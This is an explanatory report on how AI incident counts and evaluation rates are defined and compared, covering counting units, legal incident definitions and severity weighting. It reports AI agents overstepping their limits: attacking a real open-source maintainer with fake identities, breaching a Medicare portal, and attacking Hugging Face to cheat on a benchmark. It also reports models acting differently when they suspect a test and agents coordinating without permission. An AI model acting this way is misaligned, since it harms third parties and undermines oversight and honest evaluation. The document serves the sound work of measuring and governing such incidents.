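# Comparable units and counting rules for AI incidents and evaluation results

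## What makes an incident count or a test score comparable?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, government institutes that test them and public databases that track their failures all publish safety figures. Some figures count incidents, which are harmful events that involve an AI system. Some definitions also include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Other figures measure how well a model solves a set of problems, or how often it breaks its safety rules during testing. Two figures are comparable when the gap between them reflects differences between the systems rather than differences in how incidents were counted or tests were scored.

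Comparability depends on the unit of count and the counting rule. The unit of count is what is being counted, such as an event, an injured person, a test run or a single action by an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to do a job on its own). The counting rule sets what the total includes, what it merges or splits, and what period it covers.

### One episode, several totals

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. The agents had to find a hidden piece of data on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counted 19 unsanctioned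 actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from Anthropic, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The same facts can correctly be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs, 2 models or 1 report. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), one Mythos 5 run planted the same malicious installer in 145 code repositories on GitHub, the platform where programmers share software. A count of repositories would therefore be at least 145, even without the other nine runs. There is also more than one report to count. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI acknowledged the behaviour of its own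 model on the same day, so a tally of disclosures would count part of the episode twice.

Dividing runs by runs gives 10/122, or 8.2%. With so few runs the underlying rate could lie well to either side. The Wilson score interval, a standard formula for proportions from small samples, gives the range as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 in 122 the result is about 4.5% to 14.4%. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, however, and these were not. One Mythos 5 agent leaked an access token for a GitHub account, and agents in three other runs found the token and used it. The interval is thus only indicative, and the real uncertainty is probably wider. The 8.2% also averages over AISI's particular mix of models. Five of the seven models made 44 runs between them without a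 single unsanctioned action, and a mix with more of those runs would have produced a lower figure from identical behaviour.

The counts of 17 actions for Anthropic and 2 for OpenAI cannot be used to rank the companies without the number of runs behind each. If Mythos 5 had made 110 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol only 5, the same counts would make GPT-5.6 Sol look worse, at 0.4 actions per run against about 0.15. The Hacker News made this objection when it called the split "a count, not a rate".

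AISI reports that Mythos 5 made 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol made 35. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came in a single run, so Mythos 5 made the other nine of the ten runs with such actions. The share of runs with at least one action is therefore 9/43, or 20.9% (Wilson interval 11.4% to 35.2%), for Mythos 5 and 1/35, or 2.9% (0.5% to 14.5%), for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mythos 5 still comes out worse, but the size of the gap is much less certain, and the two intervals overlap slightly. AISI had misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly believed it had to leave its scope to solve the task, and AISI has not shown that the two models worked under matching conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's single run was also one of the three that used the token, which it could not have found if the Mythos 5 agent had not leaked it. Even a clean comparison of these two models would be weak evidence about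 the developers as a whole, since each has several models and they behave very differently.

### The choices inside a figure

The example depends on six choices that anyone who publishes a figure has to make, openly or not: the unit, the threshold for inclusion, the rule for merging and splitting, the period, the exposure and the conditions of observation.

Settling the unit is hard because writers use terms loosely. AISI wrote of "runs", "actions" and "cases" in its public post, while the passages of the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026) use "evaluation attempts" and "instances". Other researchers write "samples", "rollouts" or "trajectories". Two pairs of terms distinguish the main units. An event is something that happened, whether or not anyone recorded it, while a record is one entry in an incident database and may cover one event, many events or part of one. In testing, a task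 is one problem in an evaluation, and a run is one complete attempt by a model at a task.

Counting tasks can give a very different result from counting runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test that AISI ran to follow up its incident. Eight models were given the same 100 invented scenarios, each with a cybersecurity challenge and an outsider whom the agent had no permission to attack. Mythos 5 attempted each scenario five times, for a total of 500 runs, and tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60% of them, or about 300. The number of scenarios with at least one attack could be anywhere from about 60, if Mythos 5 attacked in all five runs of each, to all 100, if the attacks were spread out.

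The threshold for inclusion determines how far an event must go before it counts. In the simulated test, another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, created a fake identity in 27% of its 200 runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%. Either figure could be reported as its rate of "unsanctioned behaviour". Incident databases have the same problem, and laws also set different thresholds.

Much of the difference between 19 actions and 10 runs comes from how events are merged or split. In a comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a reader citing AISI's technical report lists seven of the 19 actions under one Mythos 5 run, including research on the maintainers, the use of fake accounts, the malicious code itself, two hidden instructions aimed at other people's AI tools, and targeted emails. If the list is right, one agent following one plan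 accounted for more than a third of the total, and someone counting plans would count those seven actions as one. AISI cautions that the 19 "were not separate incidents", and its security log records the whole affair under one number. Runs can also be merged. If the three runs that used the leaked token are all among the ten, combining them with the run that leaked it reduces the count from ten to seven.

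The period in this case was four days, from 25 to 28 July, and ended because AISI stopped the test. Scaling this up to a yearly figure would make no sense, since the episode was part of one exercise rather than a steady flow of work.

The denominator of an incident rate is exposure, the number of opportunities for harm, and the choice of denominator can affect the rate more than anything else. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents against real organisations, about one for every 47,000 runs. AISI's figure is about one run in twelve, nearly 4,000 times higher. This gap is not enough to conclude that AISI's tests were 4,000 times more dangerous, because Anthropic counted incidents while AISI counted runs. Exposure also matters, since a run in a properly sealed environment offers no opportunity to attack a third party, and including such runs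 in the denominator lowers the rate without making any agent safer.

The conditions of observation cover how the agents worked and how thoroughly anyone checked what they did. Anthropic's total later rose from three to four because a missed case came to light, with no change in how any model behaved. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* attributes the miss to the first search, which left out some transcripts. The fourth case surfaced in August, during the preparation of material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity.

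A test score depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model, which includes its tools, its limits and the way it manages context (the text a model can take into account at one time). Järviniemi and colleagues ran their scenarios without letting the harness summarise earlier work to free up space. Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs filled the context and stopped before the planned end of the test. The researchers point out that its 8% result may therefore be too low.

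The figures for Mythos 5 alone reflect all these choices. Anthropic replayed the original episode from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, against 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI ran its own replays from a later point, just before the agent submitted the malicious code. It also inserted up to 16 notes into the agent's working summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

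| What adds one to the count | Conditions | Rate for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A run with at least one unsanctioned action | AISI's original test, live internet | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| A run with an attempt to deliver malicious code | AISI's 100 simulated scenarios | 60% |
| A replay in which the agent begins the GitHub attack | Anthropic's replays from a chosen point | 83% |
| A replay in which the agent continues the attack | AISI's replays with all 16 notes | 25 of 25 (100%) |

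These figures are consistent with one another. A replay starts after the agent has failed by other routes and settled on a target, so it measures how often the agent attacks once it has reached that point. The original test also includes the runs that never got there. A reader who saw only the 21% would judge the model very differently from one who saw only the 100%.

### Who uses the figures

Outside the laboratories, two public collections supply many of the incident totals in circulation. The AI Incident Database is an open repository of alleged harms and near harms involving AI systems, and anyone can submit a report. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gathers cases from international news coverage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions.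 The database accepts near harms, whereas the OECD counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm, and calls events that could plausibly lead to harm "hazards". AISI found that nobody came to harm in the July episode, so it would count as an incident in the database but not under the OECD's definition, though the OECD could count it as a hazard.

People rely on such totals for different purposes. Testing institutes have to decide how much freedom to give an agent. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew. A rate of unsanctioned actions for each generation of models, measured under fixed conditions, could have prompted it to do so sooner. Developers use incident data to find causes and prevent a recurrence, and regulators need it to check whether a company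 has met its duty to report. Sidhu and colleagues add that public databases help forecasters and put outside pressure on developers.

Businesses that buy AI systems want to know whether a product will misbehave when they use it, and AISI's numbers are a poor guide to that. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, warns against treating them as a failure rate for commercial products, because AISI had removed safeguards that ordinary customers would have in place. It also argues that a developer, a foreign testing body, a cloud provider and a customer may all depend on one system, and that each needs a comparable account of what an agent did when it crossed a boundary. The 8.2% figure provides very little of that account if it is reported without the test conditions.

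### One developer over time, or several side by side

Some of these decisions require comparing a developer with its own past, and others require comparing developers with each other. Comparisons with a developer's own past are usually easier, because a bias that stays the same over time distorts them less.

Suppose that a developer detects and publishes a fixed share d of its true incidents N, so that its public count is C = dN. The ratio of its public counts in two years is C₂/C₁ = dN₂/dN₁ = N₂/N₁, because d cancels out. A company that finds and publishes half its incidents, and reports 10 one year and 20 the next, has correctly shown that its incidents doubled, although readers can't tell the true number from its reports alone. Between two developers, A and B, the ratio is (d_A/d_B) × (N_A/N_B), and the shares cancel only if they are equal. If A has 10 incidents and finds and publishes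 80% of them, it reports 8. If B has 20 and finds and publishes 20%, it reports 4. A then reports twice as many incidents as B despite having half as many, because it finds and publishes a larger share.

The protection lasts only while the bias stays constant, and in 2026 it rarely did. Anthropic's first search left out some transcripts and its later one covered far more, so the share d that it detects has probably changed. AISI has since begun to restrict internet access and build real-time monitoring of tests. Tighter access should give agents fewer opportunities to act, while better monitoring should detect more of what they do, so AISI's next count will not be directly comparable with the 19. Sidhu and colleagues raise a similar concern about incident databases, where categories have to change as the technology does, but continual revision breaks comparability over time.

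The same test may be biased by different amounts for different models, because models may respond differently to being tested. In the simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attempted delivery in 32% of runs, about half the rate of Mythos 5. But GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of its runs, whereas Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10%. It is therefore hard to infer from the 32% how GPT-6 Astra would behave on the real internet, and so hard to rank the two models.

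Among Anthropic's models, the rate of attempted delivery on the same scenarios fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% (one run in 300) for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they act as people intend) far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. A model that suspects such a test may behave well for that reason alone, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

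## What counts as an AI incident, and how severe must it be?

Any count of AI incidents depends on which events qualify. The definitions in use by late 2026 differ on whether an event must have caused harm, how serious the harm must be, and whether events in a developer's own tests can count.

Three of the main definitions come from public collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. Two are legal. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident", and SB 53, a California law on the most capable ("frontier") models, defines a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act adopts the California definition. The sixth comes from three US agencies: NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and NSA (the National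 Security Agency). On 16 October 2026 they published voluntary guidance on agents that exceed their limits, which they call an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use for AI, according to ExecutiveGov.

The first five entries in the table use wording from Sidhu and colleagues, who quote each text. The sixth uses wording from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The Californian law mentions model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model.

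| Definition | What qualifies | Must harm have occurred? | Near misses | Internal testing | Severity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | No | Included | Not mentioned | None |
| OECD, "AI incident" | An event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to (a) injury or harm to health, (b) disruption of critical infrastructure, (c) a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or (d) harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes | Excluded (the OECD calls them hazards) | Covered by "development" | None beyond the harm itself |
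| AIAAIC | A sudden event that "causes or potentially causes harm", becomes public and amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | No | Included | Only if the event becomes public | None stated |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | An incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to (a) death or serious harm to health, (b) "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, (c) infringement of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, or (d) serious harm to property or the environment | Yes, though (c) requires only an infringement | Excluded | Not mentioned | Yes, except in (c) |
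| SB 53 and RAISE, "critical safety incident" | (1) Theft or alteration of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or bodily injury; (2) harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises; (3) loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; (4) a model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, except in (4) | Only those that meet (4) | (4) leaves out evaluations designed to elicit the deception | Death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk |
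| NIST, NSA and CISA, "control incident" | "Significant uninstructed actions" by one or more agents that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task, or its means of human oversight | No | A separate category | Covered | The actions must be "significant" |

The AI Incident Database and the US guidance define near misses differently. The database records a "near harm" when an event almost hurt someone. In the US guidance, a "near miss" is an event that almost became a control incident, which need not hurt anyone. Suppose an agent finds a gap in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and an engineer closes the gap before the agent uses it. That is a near miss under the US guidance, but probably too remote from harm for the database to include. If the agent gets out but does no damage, the event is a control incident under the guidance, and the database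 could include it as a near harm. Adding up "near misses" from the two sources therefore mixes different stages of failure.

### Why the US agencies added a category

The control incident is a recent idea, even within NIST. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposed only two categories: attacks on AI systems, and "AI-induced incidents", in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "caused harm". A case in which an agent broke out of its task but did no damage did not clearly fit either category.

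Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Those definitions assume that someone acts without lawful authority or breaks a security policy. Eurasia Review gives the example of a purchasing agent that has permission to compare offers but not to place an order. If it places one, it has used a legitimate account for something outside its task, without any intruder or stolen password.

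The October definition covers this case with two criteria, which are whether the agent exceeded its limits and whether anybody told it to. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article by lawyers in National Law Review, distinguishes a control incident, whose source is the AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, whose target is a system or its information. One event can be both. NIST has not settled how its categories will fit together. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute is considering main guidance with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction, plus a separate document on agents that act without instructions.

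### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around the restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened both public and non-public files, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal Medicare details or compromised the wider network. The minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregate statistics, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. OpenAI said its "models took actions we did not intend", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

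Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds that the agent reached four government systems in all. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, during a review of earlier training and evaluation work, and notified the Australian government on 10 September. The scope of the review suggests the agent was being trained or tested at the time, though Asianet Newsable reported in September that this was still unclear.

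The event fits the US definition of a control incident and probably belongs in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. It falls outside California's definition and probably outside the European one. The OECD's wording leaves it unclear whether the event qualifies.

**Control incident.** The guidance covers "development, evaluation, or use", so the case can qualify even if the agent was being tested. It can also qualify even though nobody was harmed. The action appears uninstructed, because OpenAI says it did not intend it and no source mentions an outside attacker. However, the definition refers to limits "imposed by the operator", meaning OpenAI, and the blocks on the portal were the Australian government's. The case therefore qualifies only if OpenAI had at least an implicit rule that an agent doing research should not break into other people's systems. It is natural to assume such a rule,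 and the guidance mentions the compromise of a third party's system as something that can happen during a control incident. Its definitions do not specify what makes an action "significant", but few people would call unauthorised access to a government's files trivial.

The AI Incident Database could include this case because an AI system played a part and the database accepts alleged harm and near harm, without proof that anyone suffered. The argument against inclusion is that the portal held aggregate statistics and had no patient records to expose, so the near harm to people is hypothetical.

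**AIAAIC.** The event became public, as AIAAIC requires, in late September, about three months after it happened. It could plausibly have caused harm. It is less certain that it was "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis", because none of these accounts mentions the portal going down. An editor would have to count the loss of confidentiality as a loss, or the political row as a crisis.

Under the OECD definition, an event in either development or use can qualify as an incident, but it has to lead to one of the four harms. There was no injury (a) and no reported disruption of infrastructure (b). Clause (c) depends on which law the agent broke, if any, and on what that law is for. A law against unauthorised computer access might count as protecting fundamental rights if the files are personal, but that is harder to argue for aggregate statistics. Under (d), the government had to pay for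 an investigation and a taskforce, which could be called harm to property or to a community. Unless one of these readings is accepted, the event is a hazard and is not counted as an incident.

**EU AI Act.** We can test the definition on its own by supposing that the same events happened on a French portal. Clauses (a), (b) and (d) all require serious harm or disruption, and nobody has reported any. Clause (c) has no such threshold, but it requires an infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is the obvious candidate, but it applies only to personal data, so the event would probably not count unless the non-public files contained some.

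**SB 53 and RAISE.** Nobody stole model weights (clause 1), no catastrophe followed (clause 2), and even if OpenAI lost control of the agent, no one died or was injured (clause 3). Only clause 4 can apply without harm, and it covers a model that deceives its own developer. The published accounts describe how the agent got past a foreign government's restrictions but do not mention it misleading OpenAI. The exception for evaluations is not relevant, because a task about medical spending is not designed to elicit deception.

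Whether a law applies to an event is separate from whether the event meets the law's definition. OpenAI is a frontier developer based in California, so the definition, rather than the law's reach, probably keeps this case out of a Californian count. Clause (c) of the European definition mentions EU law, which builds a territorial limit into the definition itself. The US guidance is voluntary and came out four months after the event, so OpenAI had no duty under it. The public collections have no territorial limit. A count of "incidents reported under SB 53" therefore depends on both the definition and the law's reach, and a low number may mean that few events met the definition or that few developers fell under the law.

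The result would change again if an attacker had hidden instructions in a web page and the agent had followed them into the portal, an attack known as prompt injection. The US guidance treats such actions as instructed, so opening the same files would no longer count as a control incident, though the AI Incident Database could still include it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, criticises this exclusion because the victim suffers the same intrusion either way. Eurasia Review is more sympathetic and notes that different causes may need different investigations. The exclusion is reasonable for a developer looking for the cause, but it makes a count of control incidents a poor measure of how many outsiders AI agents have affected.

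The test also depends on information that outsiders may lack. In another case from 2026, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and nobody has identified the agent's operator. The attack could be a control incident, or the operator could have told the agent to do it.

### What a severity threshold removes

The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. Adding documented instances, the executive puts the number at probably more than 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The article mentions no death or bodily injury, so the incidents as described would not meet the first or third clause of SB 53, and none approaches a catastrophe. Counting only incidents with an outside victim therefore reduces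 the tally from about 30 to about 15, and applying the Californian law reduces it to zero or nearly zero.

A count of zero serious incidents in a year reveals little about the underlying rate. If serious incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in a year is e^(−λ). This chance falls to 5% when λ = −ln 0.05, or about 3, so a year without a reportable incident is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an underlying rate of up to about three a year. A developer whose true rate rose from 0.5 to 1.5 incidents a year would still have a 22% chance of reporting none in the later year. A regulator who tracks only the count of serious incidents would need many years of data, or some serious incidents, to detect the trend.

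Catastrophe thresholds are stricter still. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives California's as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. An earlier version of New York's law used 100 people or $1 billion, so adopting the Californian wording changed what New York would count and aligned the two states' counts. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but stays below both Californian thresholds. They also quote the law's first clause with property damage as a further trigger, but the wording quoted by Sidhu and colleagues omits it, so anyone building a count on that clause should check the statute.

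European rules for banks and other financial firms show that a threshold can be precise without being so high. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the criteria for a major computer incident include affecting more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasting more than 24 hours, affecting two or more member states, and having a financial impact above €100,000. A firm can check each of these from its own records. Used alone, these criteria would still miss the Medicare case, because access to a few confidential files need not affect many users or last long.

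### A stress test of incident triggers

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether the triggers in AI reporting rules catch the events they are meant to catch. They built a framework of their own from 27 candidate features, taken from AI regulation, incident databases and other fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and kept eight criteria. An assessor works through these as a flowchart:

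1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Does the event call for immediate escalation whether or not harm has followed? Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights and loss of developer control all do.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier events, so that they should be assessed together?
5. Has a recognised category of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
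6. Does containment need international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If the event was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The possible results are "escalate", which means that governments need to coordinate, "alert", which means that sharing information is enough, and "discard".

The researchers then applied the flowchart to ten documented cases, as in a cybersecurity exercise. For each case, they asked whether it would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied facts such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change. Five cases led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded. The framework worked reliably when an event had a clear beginning, was serious by itself, and had an identifiable AI cause. One such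 event was a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool.

Near misses were harder to grade. Security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm rated only 2 or 3, but it could have rated 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first. The case qualified as an alert under the eighth criterion, whereas a rule that counted only actual harm would have recorded a minor event or nothing.

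The most awkward results came from manipulation and psychological harm. In one case, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Another case concerned chatbot users in distress. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. When the researchers applied the scale's quantified descriptions, neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm, because the scale has no descriptions for emotional dependence, psychological distress or loss of dignity. Each case reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine them.

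Yet the paper lists both cases as escalated through the severity step, after grouping the individual images or conversations. This is hard to reconcile with the scores unless the assessors judged each group as a whole to be severe without support from the written scale. A second team might well have reached a different result, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors could resolve such judgements differently and that ten cases cannot represent all the risks.

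From the exercise and their reading of the laws as of April 2026, they identify four weaknesses that lead to missed events:

- Most triggers in the EU Act and SB 53 require confirmed harm, even for a risk such as stolen model weights, where the developer can see the theft but not what happens afterwards.
- The laws assess each event alone, so many small harms never add up to a large one.
- Some thresholds are impractical to test. A developer cannot easily tell from its own data whether it has infringed an EU duty that protects fundamental rights.
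- The rules look for separate events, while some harms are continuous and have no start or end.

Continuous harms do not fit an incident count, because half a million distressed users in a week could be counted as half a million incidents, one incident or none. The researchers recommend tracking the rate of such harm and raising an alarm when it exceeds an agreed tolerance, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would first need to use the same categories. OpenAI's risk factors overlap with Anthropic's measure of "disempowerment potential", which was severe in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions, but the two describe different things, so their rates can't be ranked.

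These findings are better evidence about the design of triggers than about how many events the laws miss. The researchers applied their own framework to the ten cases, rather than the EU Act or SB 53, and they have no estimate of how common each kind of missed event is. The gap in the severity scale is the firmest result because anyone can check whether a scale describes emotional dependence.

### Adding events of unequal gravity

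A plain total gives every incident that passes the threshold the same weight. If a developer reports 10 incidents one year, including a death, and 20 the next, all of them minor, its total doubles even though the worst outcome was in the first year. A total can also fall while the number of serious incidents rises.

The usual remedy is to weight each event by its severity. With n_k events at level k and a weight w_k for each level, the total is

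S = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₅n₅.

The choice of weights can change which developer looks worse, even when more severe levels always get higher weights. Suppose developer A has 12 events at level 2, while developer B has three at level 1 and one at level 4. If the weights equal the levels, A scores 12 × 2 = 24 and B scores 3 × 1 + 4 = 7, so A looks more than three times worse. If each level instead counts ten times as much as the one below (1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000), A scores 12 × 10 = 120 and B scores 3 × 1 + 1,000 = 1,003, so B looks more than eight times worse.

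A severity scale usually only ranks events from less to more severe. Adding scores makes sense only if some number of minor events equals one severe event, if harms of different kinds at the same level, such as a financial loss and an injury, are equally bad, and if all assessors grade alike. Gomez and colleagues admit that putting numbers on such different harms involves value judgements, and that casualties and property damage fit a numerical scale more easily than diffuse harms do. In practice, a harm that the scale does not describe gets a weight of zero, however many people suffer it. The scales that Gomez and colleagues examined also do not adjust for who suffers, although a sexualised fake image of a child differs from one of an adult, both in law and in its effects.

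Publishing the number of events at each level avoids most of these assumptions, and sometimes it still allows a ranking. Let N(k) be the number of events at level k or above. The weighted total can also be written as

S = w₁N(1) + (w₂ − w₁)N(2) + … + (w₅ − w₄)N(5).

Weights rise with severity, so each bracket is positive. If A has at least as many events as B at or above every level, and more at one of them, A comes out worse under any such weights. In the example, A has 12 events at level 2 or above but none at level 4, while B's only event at level 2 or above is at level 4. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about relative severity. Readers can make that judgement themselves if they have the breakdown, which they cannot recover from a single weighted score.

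### Narrow and broad definitions

Lawmakers have good reasons to keep the trigger narrow. A legal duty to report exposes a company to liability, so the company must be able to tell whether an event falls under it. The number of deaths or the cost of damage is easier to establish than whether an agent's action was "significant". A narrow trigger also limits the work for developers and regulators. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers' monitoring systems already produce many alerts that people have to check by hand. A duty to report every anomaly could make the serious cases hard to find. Gomez and colleagues see the same danger in continuous harms, where a trigger that is always on gives a regulator no information.

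The argument for a broad definition is that it gives warning before anyone is hurt. Aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, and international health rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would require reports before harm is confirmed under three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the dangerous event and its consequences. The Medicare case partly meets the third condition, since OpenAI could see what its agent did but only the Australian government could assess what the files were worth. It does not obviously meet the second. The wider claim that near misses predict disasters assumes that both have the same causes. The researchers collected no new data and do not test this assumption.

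Narrow and broad definitions of an incident can coexist if each has its own count. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the May workshop, separates formal reports of qualifying incidents to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. A law can define incidents narrowly for the reports, while the exchange uses a broad definition. Eurasia Review argues that near-miss records should at least state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Readers could then apply a different definition to the same event later, which they can't do with only a total.

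The broad count will be harder to compare because it relies more on each company's judgement. According to the National Law Review article, the voluntary US definition is likely to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That may give companies a reason to read "significant" narrowly. Participants at NIST's workshop discussed consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST, NSA and CISA list common severity scores as future work. For now, they advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents, so two developers could follow that advice and still publish different totals for the same events.

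## When do repeated or linked events count as one incident?

Anyone counting AI incidents must decide where one incident ends and the next begins. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to count a recurring failure or harm from one model across many people or deployments. There is no common rule for AI. In practice, people merge events that share a cause, a model version, a victim, a time window, a developer decision or a news story, and each criterion gives a different total.

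### Two cases under six merging rules

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of problems in which an agent must find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face says an agent broke in to try to cheat on this test, having inferred that the platform might hold the reference solutions, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face wrote of one "agent" and counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

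Outside investigators later raised the number of known attackers several hundredfold, but the number of organisations breached stayed at one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day attack that agents coordinated on a shared message board without permission. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, rather than the one or two assumed in earlier accounts. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

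The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, were more scattered. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes them to Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, in tests dating back to April.

The starting point of the Hugging Face attack is also unclear. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes two earlier events involving Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. In May, agents used it to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. OpenAI classes both as activity "prior to incident". The table gives the totals with and without them.

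| Events count as one if they share | Hugging Face attack alone | Attack plus the May and early-July events | Anthropic's breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each agent counts separately) | About 700 | At least 700 | At least 3 |
| A cause | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| A model version | Several | Several | 3 |
| A victim | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A time window of one week | 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 to 3 |
| A decision by the developer | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
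| A news story | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Which of the two developers has more incidents depends on the unit counted. Anthropic has three incidents and OpenAI has one if each victim counts as an incident. They have the same number if each news story counts as one, and OpenAI has about 700 if each agent does.

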